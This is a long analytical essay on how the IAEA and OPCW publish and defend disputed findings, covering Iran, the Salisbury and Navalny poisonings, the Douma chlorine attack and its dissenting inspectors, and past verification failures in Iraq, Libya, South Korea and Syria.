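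In its June 2025 rebuttal, Iran dismissed the main findings as "entirely derived" from Israeli documents. It also complained that the agency had made new claims without discussing them with Iran first, such as the presence of cylinders for uranium gas at Varamin, and had never shown it the documents behind them. If that is accurate, the complaint about procedure is fair, because a government can't comment usefully on a document it hasn't seen, and both treaty bodies test their findings partly by giving governments an early chance to respond.

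But the word "entirely" is wrong, because inspectors found man-made uranium particles at several of the undeclared locations, and that evidence did not depend on any intelligence service. Iran did not deny that the particles were there, but wrote that the only explanation it had found was sabotage, meaning that an enemy had planted them. Readers can't rule this out from a published report, but Iran would have to explain how saboteurs contaminated more than one site, and the Board noted that Iran had offered no technically credible answer.

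Other claims in the assessment are harder for an outsider to judge. Particles can show that uranium was at a site, but they are weak evidence of whether the site belonged to an organised programme or what its managers intended. For those claims, the agency presumably relied more on documents and satellite images. Iran objected, for example, that the agency had used one poor-quality image to conclude that containers went from Varamin to Turquzabad. The Board's resolution repeats the conclusions about the particles and about the organised programme with the same confidence.

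Maslov and Ustinov propose that the IAEA should use intelligence to plan inspections, and above all to draw conclusions, only where the secretariat would be willing to openly justify doing so to member states. They report that Western governments called such ideas micromanagement, and that an American official accused Russia of trying to weaken the agency's ability to use all available information.

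The Russian proposal would do the most damage at the planning stage. Governments often share intelligence on condition that nobody reveals how they got it, so they would share fewer tips if the agency had to defend each one in public. An unreliable tip leads to a wasted visit and some inconvenience and embarrassment for the inspected state. The proposal makes more sense for conclusions, because these can lead to sanctions. The agency could meet much of the concern by stating which findings rest on its own samples and measurements and which would fail without another government's documents. Readers who distrusted that government could then discount the second kind.

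The two diplomats also observe that almost all the Board's findings of non-compliance drew on third-party information. They mean this as a warning about manipulation, but it is also the best argument for using intelligence, since on their account the agency would otherwise have missed most of the violators it has caught.

### When the Director General tells interviewers more

The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group that studies the agency's reports on Iran, has complained that governments got too little information. In its view, the June 2026 reports disclosed less than Grossi had in interviews.

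A delegate who read only the IAEA's official June report would have known less about Iran's enriched uranium than someone who followed the news. In March 2026, according to Reuters, Grossi said the agency believed that a significant amount of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was in the Isfahan tunnels. Murphy reports an agency estimate of more than 200 kg at one site. In the June report, though, the IAEA wrote that it could not provide "any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts" of the stockpile. It said that Iran had stored the material in the tunnels and described the traffic outside, but gave no estimate of what was still there.

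The agency's report to the Board already contains estimates. It gives the stockpile as of June 2025 to a tenth of a kilogram and explains how much of it inspectors had verified. The agency could have treated the 200 kg in the same way, giving its reasons for believing the figure and the date of the last good evidence, so that governments could question it. This weakens the obvious defence, which is that a report should contain what the agency has verified, while an interview can include what its chief believes. Including the estimate in an official document would still have carried a risk that a resolution or a military briefing would repeat it as fact.

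### Why the detail did not settle the dispute

Support for action against Iran grew over the last three votes. The same 35 governments held seats for all three, because the Board's membership changes only in September, after the General Conference. Over those ten months, votes in favour rose from 19 to 23 and abstentions fell from 12 to eight. Russia, China and Niger voted against both the first and the last of the three resolutions. The counts add up to only 34 each time, so one member apparently did not vote. By the last vote, Iran had kept inspectors away from the enriched uranium for more than a year, which is a simpler explanation for the growing support than anything the agency published.

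Publication could hardly have changed these governments' minds, because they had already read the same restricted reports and still disagreed. After the referral, Russia and China said in a joint statement with Iran that the decision lacked a legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter. They did not dispute the weight of the uranium or the presence of the particles, so more detail about either would not have answered their objections.

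The Board was not divided over Syria that September, even though the agency's report was confidential, because Syria's new government had cooperated with the inspectors. The agency published far more about Iran, but the Board remained divided because the inspectors had nothing new to report from the most important sites.

People outside government gained more from the releases. They could check the date and grounds of the non-compliance finding against the resolution and see that a respected journal had got both wrong. They could compare Iran's explanation of the particles with the agency's and see that both sides accepted the particles were real. They still could not examine the laboratory results or the Israeli documents, so they had to decide whom to believe about what Iran had been doing at Varamin 20 years earlier.

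## How has the OPCW defended findings when its evidence was disputed?

The OPCW has faced its hardest disputes over poisonings and chemical attacks, where the accused government usually denies involvement and hardly anyone outside the organisation can test a sample. In 2018 it published two pages about a poisoning in England. A chlorine attack took place in Syria a month after the poisoning, and the OPCW's final report on it ran to more than 130 pages. By the time that report came out, the argument over the attack had lasted almost five years.

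### Salisbury: a two-page summary

In March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia collapsed in Salisbury, England. A police officer, Nicholas Bailey, also fell ill. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Britain also asked the OPCW for technical assistance, which lets the organisation identify a chemical without investigating who used it.

The OPCW team checked the three patients' photo identification, took their blood and collected its own samples from contaminated places. It also asked for portions of the samples British officials had taken, so it could test Britain's analysis. The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018) confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical and added that it was very pure. The summary left the chemical's name and structure for a classified report to member states.

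Britain had asked the OPCW to send that report to every member state and to publish the summary, according to the OPCW's *Salisbury incident* page. Russia is a member state, so the accused government could read the chemical's name but the British public could not. The OPCW did not explain in the summary why it withheld the name. The obvious reason is the risk of proliferation, but that better justifies withholding the chemical's structure than its name, since newspapers were already calling the poison Novichok, after a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed.

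Readers interpreted the two-page summary very differently. The Jordan Times reported that the OPCW had confirmed the nerve agent came from Russia. As the former British diplomat Craig Murray (2018) pointed out in *OPCW Salisbury Report Confirms Nothing But the Identity of the Chemical*, the summary contains no such finding. He also argued that the chemical could have come from scores of countries. But the OPCW's silence on origin was not evidence in Russia's favor, because Britain had not asked it to trace the poison.

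Russia based its main technical challenge on a leak. In April its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, cited what he called confidential results from a Swiss laboratory and said it had found BZ, a chemical that incapacitates people. The OPCW's Director-General replied that OPCW staff had put an ingredient of BZ in a control sample to check the laboratory's work, and that it had nothing to do with Salisbury. This was a good answer, but readers of the OPCW's summary could not have worked it out because the summary did not mention control samples.

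That summer the same poison made two more people ill in nearby Amesbury, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died. This time the OPCW (2018) published the purity of one sample, 97–98 per cent, and stated that the chemical was the same as in Salisbury. This linked the two poisonings publicly without revealing the chemical's structure.

### Navalny: whose consent counted

In August 2020 Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, fell ill on a flight from Siberia and went to Berlin for treatment. Germany asked the OPCW for technical assistance. An OPCW team took blood and urine samples from him in hospital, and the laboratories found a nerve agent closely related to the Novichoks on the Convention's list of controlled chemicals. In October, with Germany's agreement, the OPCW published a short summary and again gave the chemical's name only to governments.

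Navalny had fallen ill in Russia, but the request and the samples came from Germany, so the OPCW needed Germany's consent to publish, and Russia could not block the release. Russia also asked the OPCW to visit, but the two sides never agreed on the terms and the visit did not take place. Navalny could also release information about himself. With his permission, his Berlin doctors described his symptoms and treatment in *The Lancet* that December, in much more detail than the OPCW had published.

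### How the OPCW protects a sample

In all these cases readers had to trust samples they couldn't examine. As a precaution, OPCW staff give each sample a code and a numbered seal when they collect or receive it, and they record everyone who handles it. At the OPCW's own laboratory in the Netherlands, staff check the seal, divide the sample and pack the portions with control samples. Some of the controls contain a known chemical and others don't, so the OPCW is likely to notice if a laboratory contaminates its samples or reports what it expects to find.

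The portions then go to at least two designated laboratories, which are outside laboratories that have passed the OPCW's proficiency tests by identifying chemicals without knowing in advance what they were. The OPCW publishes the list of designated laboratories each year but keeps secret which of them analysed a particular sample. This secrecy makes it harder for a government to pressure a laboratory, but it also stops outsiders from checking whether the OPCW keeps using the same ones.

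Split samples give outsiders the best protection against mistaken findings. If the inspected government has part of the same sample, it can run its own tests and publish any results that contradict the OPCW's. Readers then don't have to rely only on the OPCW's word, because a government with a strong reason to find mistakes has been able to check its work.

None of this shows what happened to an object before anyone collected it. In Syria that was a serious gap.

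### What the OPCW first concluded about Douma

In April 2018 Syrian government forces were trying to recapture Douma, a town near Damascus, from an armed opposition group. On the evening of 7 April people there reported a gas attack. Videos showed dozens of bodies in an apartment building with a yellow gas cylinder on its roof terrace. A second cylinder lay on a bed in an empty building nearby, below a hole in the roof. A week later the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites in response.

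The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission had to establish whether anyone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, but not who had used it. Its inspectors reached the first building 14 days after the attack and the second after 18 days, when Russian military police were guarding both. By then the bodies had been buried. The mission considered exhuming them, but Syria set conditions, and the mission dropped the idea because so much time had passed.

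The mission published its final report on 1 March 2019. Al-Bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* (2019) notes that the mission was more confident in some findings than in others. The mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon. It considered the chemical "likely" to have been chlorine gas and thought it "possible" that the gas had come from the two cylinders. Syria and Russia maintained that opposition groups and the White Helmets, a rescue organisation, had staged the scene.

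The two governments sent detailed objections, which the OPCW (2019) published with its replies. Some of the replies were strong. Russia argued that traces of the explosive TNT near the second cylinder showed that a shell had made the hole in the roof. The OPCW pointed out that laboratories had found TNT in 20 different samples, as one would expect in a town under bombardment. Russia also complained that Syria got its portions of the samples only after six months and a good deal of pressure. That complaint was reasonable, but Syria did receive portions of all 81 samples that the inspectors had collected in Douma, and neither government's objections included a contrary result from them.

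Other replies were weak. Russia had compared the published results for 33 environmental samples and found that the two laboratories agreed on a chlorinated compound only once. Laboratories can report different compounds if they use different methods or search for different things, but the OPCW didn't offer that explanation or any other. It replied that each laboratory's findings "are considered factual". Russia also asked how gas from an opening about three centimetres wide on a damaged, airy top floor could have killed people two or three floors below. The OPCW answered that the mission had not tried to relate the number of deaths to the amount of gas.

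Russia did not contest that chlorine might have been present on the cylinders. Its main argument was that someone had carried them into place.

### The inspectors who disagreed

In May 2019 a website run by the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, a group of academics, published a leaked document called "Engineering Assessment of Two Cylinders Observed at the Douma Incident". Its author was Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector, who considered it more probable that people had placed both cylinders by hand than that an aircraft had dropped them. Henderson gave three main reasons:

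- a cylinder falling from 500 metres or more would have gone right through the roof of the first building, but it had stopped in the hole
- the second cylinder, once deformed, could not have passed through the hole above it with its valve intact
- nothing could explain how that cylinder then moved sideways and landed on the bed

WikiLeaks published more documents later that year. In one email from June 2018, a member of the mission complained that a draft report made the evidence sound too conclusive. The chlorinated compounds were mostly present in traces, in some cases one or two parts per billion, and household bleach might have produced them. According to minutes of a meeting that month, toxicologists told OPCW staff that the victims' symptoms did not fit chlorine.

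A former inspector made a broader claim in a statement to an informal meeting of Security Council members in January 2020. According to a document circulated by the United Nations (2020), he said the team had "serious misgivings" by July 2018 about whether a chemical attack had occurred. He also said he was not a whistleblower, held the OPCW in the highest regard, and thought science and engineering should settle the matter.

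The leaked documents show that some staff disagreed with the Douma report and thought their managers had ignored them, which would be troubling even if those staff were wrong about the cylinders. The leaks don't support the much broader conclusions that the OPCW's critics drew. Consortium News' *New Leaks Shatter OPCW's Attacks on Douma Whistleblowers* (2020) presented the documents as proof that senior officials had shut out the inspectors and distorted the evidence. *How the OPCW's investigation of the Douma incident was nobbled* called for an independent re-examination of all the OPCW's earlier investigations in Syria.

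Fernando Arias, the Director-General, said the mission had left out the engineering document because it "pointed at possible attribution", which was outside its remit (reported by SABC News). This is hard to accept, because whether a cylinder fell or someone carried it there bears directly on whether there was an attack. The mission had also asked three outside experts about the damage and published their view that the falling cylinders had caused it. If that was within the remit, an opposing calculation about the same damage should have been too.

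The OPCW had a better defence available, because the three experts came from different countries, used different methods and all disagreed with Henderson. But it kept their full reports secret, so readers could compare the leaked assessment only with a summary of the experts' findings.

### An inquiry into the leak

In July 2019 Arias opened an investigation into possible breaches of confidentiality. It examined how the document got out, not whether its argument was right. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) calls Henderson "Inspector A" and a second man "Inspector B". In *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General*, Melono (2020) told governments that she had led the investigation, with help from two outside investigators. The outside investigators may well have been independent, but Melono was deputy to the official whose decisions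 the two inspectors had criticised.

The investigators interviewed 29 witnesses, but both inspectors refused to take part. Arab News' *Russian denials of Syria chemical attack undermined by inquiry* reports that the investigators found Inspector A had written a personal document with incomplete information. They also found that Inspector B had joined the mission in Damascus but not gone to the sites in Douma, because he lacked the necessary training. He left the OPCW in August 2018, before the mission did most of its work, but kept contacting staff about the case.

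These findings matter because someone who left early may not know what the later evidence showed. But they don't settle the technical argument, because the correctness of a calculation based on the measurements of a hole doesn't depend on who wrote it, and anyone with the full file could have checked it. The *Note Verbal* (2020) from the Permanent Mission of the Syrian Arab Republic to the OPCW lists further questions about the inquiry, which Syria wanted the organisation to answer and publish. The dispute had grown from what happened in Douma to how the OPCW treats its own staff.

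### What the second investigation added

In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted to let the organisation identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, and the Secretariat created the Investigation and Identification Team to do this. Russia considered the decision unlawful and refused to help. Syria never let the team visit Douma, and in 2021 it reported that an airstrike had destroyed both cylinders.

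After the team had spent two years on the case, the OPCW (2023) concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders and that the gas had killed 43 people, all of whom the team could name. "Reasonable grounds" means that a sufficient and reliable body of information supports the conclusion. Fact-finding bodies commonly use this standard, which is lower than the standard of proof in a criminal court. The team stressed that it was not a court and could not make a final finding that Syria had broken the Convention.

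The team had 66 witness statements and results from 70 samples, and it consulted ten outside experts and specialists. Fourteen witnesses put the attack between 19:10 and 19:40. Observers recorded activity that hour at only one of the seven air bases within helicopter range, Dumayr, where five Mi-8/17 helicopters took off between 19:00 and 19:40. Russia flew the same type in Syria. The team attributed the attack to Syria partly because it had no conclusive information about any other air force, and partly because seven Mi-8/17s were at Dumayr under a Syrian general's command.

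The team acknowledged that it could not establish several things, such as whether one or two helicopters had dropped the cylinders and who had given the order. At least two sources told the team that Syrian officers at Dumayr had discussed using chlorine that evening. The team included this account but did not rely on it, because it could not corroborate the account well enough.

Despite its length, the report left out a good deal. The team did not identify who had recorded the flights, and the three expert reports from the first investigation stayed secret. The team also failed to conceal a name it had redacted. It blacked out the name of a Syrian general who had met Vladimir Putin, but wrote in the next sentence that Putin had congratulated "Al-Hassan".

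### Which objections did the later report answer?

The team discussed Henderson's assessment directly and took up most of the other technical objections:

| Objection | What the team found in 2023 | Does this answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| A cylinder falling 500 metres would have gone through the first roof | Nothing in the assessment justified a minimum of 500 metres; a fall of about 175 metres matches the damage | Yes |
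| The second cylinder could not fit through the hole | The hole was 166 cm long and the damaged cylinder with its frame about 150 cm | Yes, though the 150 cm is an estimate |
| It could not have reached the bed | It could have turned over and bounced off the floor | Only shows that it was possible |
| Gas from the roof could not have killed people on lower floors | In computer models, every floor became deadly within three minutes | Yes, if the models' assumptions are sound |
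| Syrian helicopters stayed above 2,000 metres over towns | The attack came after sunset, and helicopters could have flown below 1,000 metres | Partly; neither Syria nor Russia supplied flight records |
| The chlorinated compounds were only traces | Their pattern fits gas spreading from the cylinders | Partly; the team did not give the concentrations |
| Toxicologists had doubted that chlorine caused the symptoms | A new toxicologist found them consistent with a large, rapid release | Partly; the team did not discuss the earlier advice |

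One of the team's experts simulated almost 80,000 falls, using a range of heights chosen to produce the right impact speeds. A change of four degrees in the cylinder's starting angle could turn a flat landing into a nose-first one. Despite their number, the simulations therefore show only that a cylinder dropped from a helicopter could have caused the damage.

The physical tests are more persuasive. Specialists dropped a replica from 16 metres, slightly more than the height difference between the second building and its taller neighbour, and it did not break through a copy of the roof. At the first building, the steel bars in the concrete were bent inwards, and the team found no sign that explosives or tools had made the hole.

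The team also argued that each cylinder with its metal frame weighed nearly 300 kilograms, too much to carry unnoticed up several flights of stairs during a bombardment. But that is the weight with a full cylinder, and anyone faking an attack with bleach could have used empty ones.

The chemical evidence against bleach as the source is fairly strong. Chlorine gas and bleach both react with compounds called phenols, but the team's expert found no record of bleach producing tetrachlorophenol, which has four chlorine atoms. Laboratories found this compound on a pillow cover and in wall paint near the second cylinder. Some wood pesticides also contain it, but always with a related compound that was missing here. Conifer wood from both buildings contained two other chemicals, and according to the expert, chlorine is the only single substance that would produce both.

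At the first building, the tetrachlorophenol came from a piece of concrete that somebody outside the OPCW had collected the day after the attack. The team reconstructed who had held it until a designated laboratory received it in July 2018. Sceptics can reasonably give that sample less weight, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it, because OPCW inspectors themselves collected the wood and a copper wire whose corrosion also pointed to chlorine gas.

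The chemical evidence cannot show how the cylinders arrived. In 2019 Syria suggested that someone had put the second cylinder on the bed and then opened the valve, and real chlorine would leave the same traces however the cylinder got there. The impact damage and flight records counted against this version, and the team found no evidence that people had carried the cylinders in. The bodies in the videos also counted against it, because the team found no wounds on them and their stiffness was consistent with deaths that evening. Anyone staging the scene with real gas would have had to kill 43 people in the building or bring in people who had just died of the same poison elsewhere.

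The evidence as a whole makes a helicopter attack by far the most likely explanation. The team answered Henderson's first two points, and on the third it only needed to show that the cylinder could have reached the bed.

### Did publishing more reduce the dispute?

Arias presented the findings on Syria to the Security Council, as UN News reported in *'Reasonable grounds' to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine attack*, but Syria and Russia rejected them. Russia had also rejected Britain's case over Salisbury, where the OPCW made only two pages public. The two cases aren't a fair test of whether a longer report persuades more governments, because Britain invited the OPCW in and gave it access to patients, samples and British test results, whereas in Syria the accused government controlled the sites.

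The OPCW's longer reports made disputes over its findings more precise. After Salisbury, outsiders could discuss little except what the OPCW had left out, but its reporting on Douma included enough detail for them to argue about the length of a hole, the height of a fall or which compounds a laboratory had found in a pillow cover. Some of those disputes can be resolved, and a reader can follow them without taking a side on Syria.

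The OPCW also did some harm by publishing details without explaining them. The 2019 report let Russia see that the laboratories' results rarely matched, and the OPCW then declined to explain why. Four years later the team named several important compounds that more than one laboratory had found. The first report would have been easier to defend if it had included a page on how laboratories' results can differ.

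### How to record a disagreement

In ordinary inspections, the Convention allows inspectors to attach "differing observations" to their confidential final report. The Fact-Finding Mission worked under separate terms that the OPCW had agreed with Syria, and its published report on Douma contained no dissent. *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission* criticizes the report for being unsigned and says that in March 2019 the Executive Council voted down a proposal for all the mission's members to brief governments. A briefing could have exposed inspectors to pressure from hostile governments, but without one, delegates had no official way of learning that some staff disagreed.

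A written dissent would carry less risk. The inspector could set out the calculation in the classified report under a code letter, like those the OPCW later used for Inspectors A and B. Someone who had seen all the evidence but not drafted the main findings could then write a reply. The public version would need only a few lines on what the disagreement was about, why the mission took a different view, and whether the conclusion would change if the inspector were right.

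Publishing dissent carries two risks. OPCW staff come from its member states, and a government might press one of its nationals to object. The accused government would also quote any published dissent in its speeches. But secrecy did not prevent the leak or the speeches in the Douma case, and requiring evidence for each objection and printing the reply beside it would limit both problems. Under such a rule, governments could have read Henderson's calculation and the experts' reply together in March 2019. Instead, they got the calculation from a website that May and the full reply in January 2023.

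## Did the public conclusions turn out to be right?

Disputes like the one over Douma can last for years because nobody new can examine the evidence. Occasionally a war, a change of government or a change of policy opens a country's sites, and outsiders can compare what the inspectors published with what was there. In the best-known cases, the published statements were mostly accurate but covered much less than many readers assumed.

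### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and in the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly checked its declared research reactors and their fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. At the time, the agency published one yearly conclusion covering all the material it safeguarded, including Iraq's, rather than a separate conclusion for each group of states. It found no sign that anyone had diverted a significant amount of this material.

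After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. Within months they had found a large secret programme. Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium by several methods, including electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used for its first bomb and later abandoned as inefficient. It had also worked on a weapon design. Some of the secret work was done at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that the inspectors had not visited.

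The agency's statement about declared material was still true, because all the reactor fuel was accounted for, but it had nearly become false. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq started a crash effort to take the highly enriched uranium out of that fuel and build one bomb. Inspectors checked the fuel that November and found nothing missing, and they didn't learn of the effort until 1995. The bombing that began in January 1991 had ended it.

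The main fault was a narrow mandate, which the agency and its member states had largely imposed on themselves. The model safeguards agreement covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, but inspectors had confined themselves to what governments declared. The agency's analysis was also weak, making little use of satellite images or information about what Iraq was buying abroad. As a result, nobody at the agency was putting together the clues that might have justified a request to inspect other sites.

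The Board changed the rules in stages. In 1992, it confirmed that inspectors could look for undeclared material and told states to submit the design of a new nuclear facility as soon as they decided to build it. Previously, states could wait until about six months before nuclear material arrived. The agency began taking environmental samples, and in 1997 the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol.

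The agency also changed the wording of its yearly conclusions, eventually splitting its single statement into the broader conclusion and the weaker sentence about declared material. The old statement already covered only material under safeguards, but the newer wording makes that limit easier to see.

North Korea was an early test of the new methods. In 1992 it declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. Laboratory analysis of samples from the site indicated that it had done so more than once, and the IAEA challenged the declaration within a year.

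### Libya and South Korea

The reforms did much less in states that had not accepted an additional protocol. Libya had none in force in December 2003, when it announced it would give up a secret nuclear weapons programme. It had done undeclared nuclear work since the early 1980s, and had bought centrifuges and weapon design documents from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan. It had carried out some of the earlier experiments at Tajura, where the agency was inspecting a research reactor.

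The agency's public conclusions had covered only the material that Libya had placed under safeguards, so they were again correct in a narrow sense. The main problem this time was limited access, but the agency also lacked information that American and British officials had. Those officials had negotiated secretly with Libya for months, and had intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts, before the agency learned how far the programme had gone.

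South Korea's case came to light the following year through the additional protocol. The protocol entered into force there in February 2004, and in August, while making its first declarations under it, the government disclosed that scientists had used lasers to enrich a small amount of uranium in 2000. They had produced about 0.2 grams, enriched to about 10 per cent on average and 77 per cent at most. Scientists had also separated about 0.7 grams of plutonium in 1982. The agency defines a significant quantity of plutonium as 8 kilograms, more than 10,000 times what the scientists had separated.

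In the late 1990s, inspectors had already found traces of plutonium in samples from a former research site in Seoul and had asked the government about them. South Korea had also limited what they could see of its laser work. In its public statements from those years, the agency mentioned none of this and included South Korea among the states whose material it said was in order. In this case, limited access delayed the discovery, and confidentiality kept readers from knowing that the agency had an unanswered question.

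The agency had a reason to keep quiet, because traces of plutonium can have an innocent explanation and publishing them could have damaged a government that had done very little wrong. But it could have reported how many states had unresolved sample results without naming any. That would have warned readers that the agency could use a standard sentence while an inquiry was still open.

The OPCW faced a similar problem in Libya. After joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004, Libya declared about 25 tonnes of sulfur mustard in bulk storage and more than 3,000 empty bombs. The OPCW verified the destruction of the bombs and then of about half the mustard before fighting halted the work in 2011. After Muammar Gaddafi was overthrown that year, the new authorities declared several hundred mustard-filled munitions that his government had concealed, and OPCW inspectors confirmed the find in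 January 2012.

The OPCW's published destruction figures had been right about the declared stockpile. Its routine inspections take place at declared sites, and it had not publicly warned that Libya might be hiding filled shells. The problem was again a lack of access, but this time governments had a way to get it. Under the Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any place in another member's territory, and no government had asked for one in Libya.

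### What the OPCW said about Syria under Assad

Syria joined the Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. It declared roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped remove in 2014. The OPCW later verified that all of these chemicals and all 27 declared production facilities had been destroyed.

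In 2014 the OPCW also set up a Declaration Assessment Team to find out whether Syria had declared everything. The team examined documents, interviewed people who had worked on the weapons, and took samples. When it found an inconsistency, it opened an "outstanding issue", which stayed open until Syria had explained it adequately. In its report on 2024, the OPCW counted 26 such issues in ten years. Seven had been resolved and 19 were still open when Assad fled in December 2024.

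The team also got Syria to amend its declaration 20 times. The amendments added a production facility, four research and development facilities, activities involving six more chemical warfare agents and a substantial number of munitions. These were large omissions, and each admission gave inspectors another reason to doubt the rest of the declaration.

The public could follow much of this at the time. In June 2024 the UN Secretary-General sent the Security Council the OPCW's 129th monthly report on Syria (Guterres, 2024, *Letter dated 26 June 2024 from the Secretary-General*). In it, the OPCW's Director-General repeated that Syria's declaration could not be considered accurate and complete, and reported serious concerns about unexpected chemicals in samples that the team had collected at two declared sites between 2020 and 2023. The OPCW had asked Syria for "scientifically plausible" explanations,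 and warned that poor ones might lead it to open more issues.

The monthly report did not name the two sites or the chemicals. It was more specific about a government research centre at Barzah, where inspectors had found a chemical from category 2.B.04 of the Convention's lists in November 2018. This category includes ingredients and breakdown products of nerve agents. Syria still provided no new technical information during another inspection six years later.

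The OPCW had also told readers that the open issues mattered because they involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified chemical agents and munitions. Readers could not judge each issue for themselves, since the details went to governments in classified notes. Governments acted on the OPCW's warnings. In 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons, reveal the facilities behind three attacks in March 2017 and resolve the open issues. Syria did none of this, and in 2021 the conference of all parties suspended several of its rights.

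Syria's obstruction was a large part of the problem. Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) reports that the OPCW proposed consultations for May 2021. Syria replied in August, suggested October and then refused a visa to a team member who had visited repeatedly over seven years. The investigators trying to identify who was responsible for attacks could not enter the country at all. Global Issues' *Syria* (2025) reports that Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's Director-General, spoke of "eleven years of obstruction" when he went to Damascus after Assad's fall.

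Member states could have demanded a challenge inspection in Syria, as they could have in Libya. The OPCW recorded no request for one anywhere in 2024, although 19 issues were open. Governments may have been reluctant because an inspection that found nothing would have given Assad a propaganda victory. A challenge inspection also needs a location, and the inspectors suspected hidden weapons but do not seem to have known where to look.

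The OPCW weakened its own warning in one respect. In the introduction to its report on 2024, it celebrates the elimination of stockpiles declared by "all eight former possessor States Parties", one of which is Syria. The word "declared" makes the sentence accurate about the stockpiles, but "former possessor" implies that Syria no longer had chemical weapons. The OPCW had been telling governments for years that it could not confirm this. The 19 open issues appear only several pages later.

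### What inspectors have found since

OPCW teams began visiting suspected sites in March 2025, with the new government's help. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), its monthly report for May, Assad's government had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, and the OPCW now had information that more than 100 others might have been involved.

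By then OPCW teams had visited more than 20 locations, collected 19 samples and interviewed former weapons experts. They judged that Syria might have been obliged to declare at least four of the locations. In August 2025 they sampled decaying barrels that had been buried, and laboratories found a chemical warfare agent. Laboratories found a second agent in further samples taken from the barrels in January 2026. The OPCW did not publish the name of either agent.

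Inspectors made the biggest discovery in May 2026, when they found dozens of chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, at undeclared sites in central Syria and near the northern coast. They also found chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (Sampson, 2026) reports that the bombs were of the same type as those used in a chemical attack on Ltamenah in March 2017. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's top disarmament official, told the Security Council that the rockets were of the type used in Ghouta (*Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, UN Geneva, 2026).

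These finds confirm the warning that the declaration was incomplete. They also support the case that Assad's forces carried out the sarin attacks, which his government had denied, because the programme it had hidden included weapons of the same types. They are less relevant to Douma, where the dispute was about chlorine cylinders.

Russia remained unconvinced. Its delegate questioned how quickly the OPCW seemed to be assigning blame and said that the organisation had "long ago compromised itself", according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Some caution is reasonable, because the new government has an interest in incriminating the old one and nearly a year and a half passed between Assad's fall and the discovery. But the OPCW had recorded undeclared agents, unexplained chemicals and missing munitions for a decade before the new government existed. The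 new government could not have invented that evidence, and the finds fit it.

Others have claimed more than the OPCW did. *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, written by Abdulghany for the Syrian Network for Human Rights, argues that the OPCW has now confirmed the declaration to be "a deliberate fraud". Deliberate deception is by far the most likely explanation, given the amount hidden. But in its May report, the OPCW listed what inspectors had found and noted that it was still analysing the chemicals. It made no finding about intent when it announced the discovery.

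Abdulghany counts more than 70 rockets and bombs. Syria added 42 of the bombs to its declaration, and the OPCW verified their destruction in August 2026. This was the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014. Sabrina Dallafior, Arias's successor as Director-General, announced the destruction at the yearly conference in November, and Ibrahim (2026), in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, reported her speech for the Syrian state news agency. Dallafior also said that inspectors had found more suspected production or weapons equipment earlier that month.

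Access has not solved every problem. Syria reported 75 undeclared cylinders near Aleppo, which then disappeared, and the army opened an investigation. Inspectors had to leave the country on 17 March 2026, after the war with Iran began, and did not return until security improved. Israel had also bombed chemical weapons sites after Assad's fall, which may have destroyed evidence along with weapons. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, does not expect the country ever to produce a completely accurate declaration.

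The governments restored Syria's rights before the inspectors had finished. The 2021 decision required Syria to first complete all the measures the Council had demanded in 2020. In May 2026 the OPCW recorded that Syria had completed none of them. But in November 2025 the conference had already changed this condition, allowing the Council to restore the rights after "taking into account any progress made". The OPCW did so in July, citing a significant change in circumstances (Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026)). Governments were rewarding cooperation, as they did in the IAEA Board's decision on Syria two months later, so the restored rights do not prove that the chemical weapons were gone.

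### Why nobody can calculate an error rate

These cases can't show how often the two organisations' reassuring conclusions are wrong, because they came to light through unusual events. Iraq lost a war, the governments of Libya and Syria fell, Libya had earlier negotiated away its nuclear programme, and South Korea voluntarily disclosed what it had done. A state that had successfully deceived inspectors would still appear compliant if no such event had exposed it.

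Suppose that 100 states receive a clean conclusion and four of them are hiding weapons. The record will show one error if one of those four governments falls and its successor opens the files, and four errors if this happens to all four. The inspectors' work is the same in both cases, so the apparent error rate depends on politics.

The broader conclusion has a better public record than the weaker sentence. No secret nuclear weapons programme has publicly come to light in a state that held the broader conclusion at the time. That is encouraging but proves little. If someone checks *n* independent conclusions and finds no errors, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the true error rate is about 3/*n*. For the 75 states that received the broader conclusion for 2025, the limit would be 3/75, or 4 per cent.

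This assumes that every error would have come to light. If only one in five does, the same clean record is compatible with an error rate of up to 3/(75 × 0.2), or 20 per cent. Nobody knows the real share. Adding up conclusions from many years would not help much, because they are not independent. A state that successfully hides a programme one year will probably do so the next.

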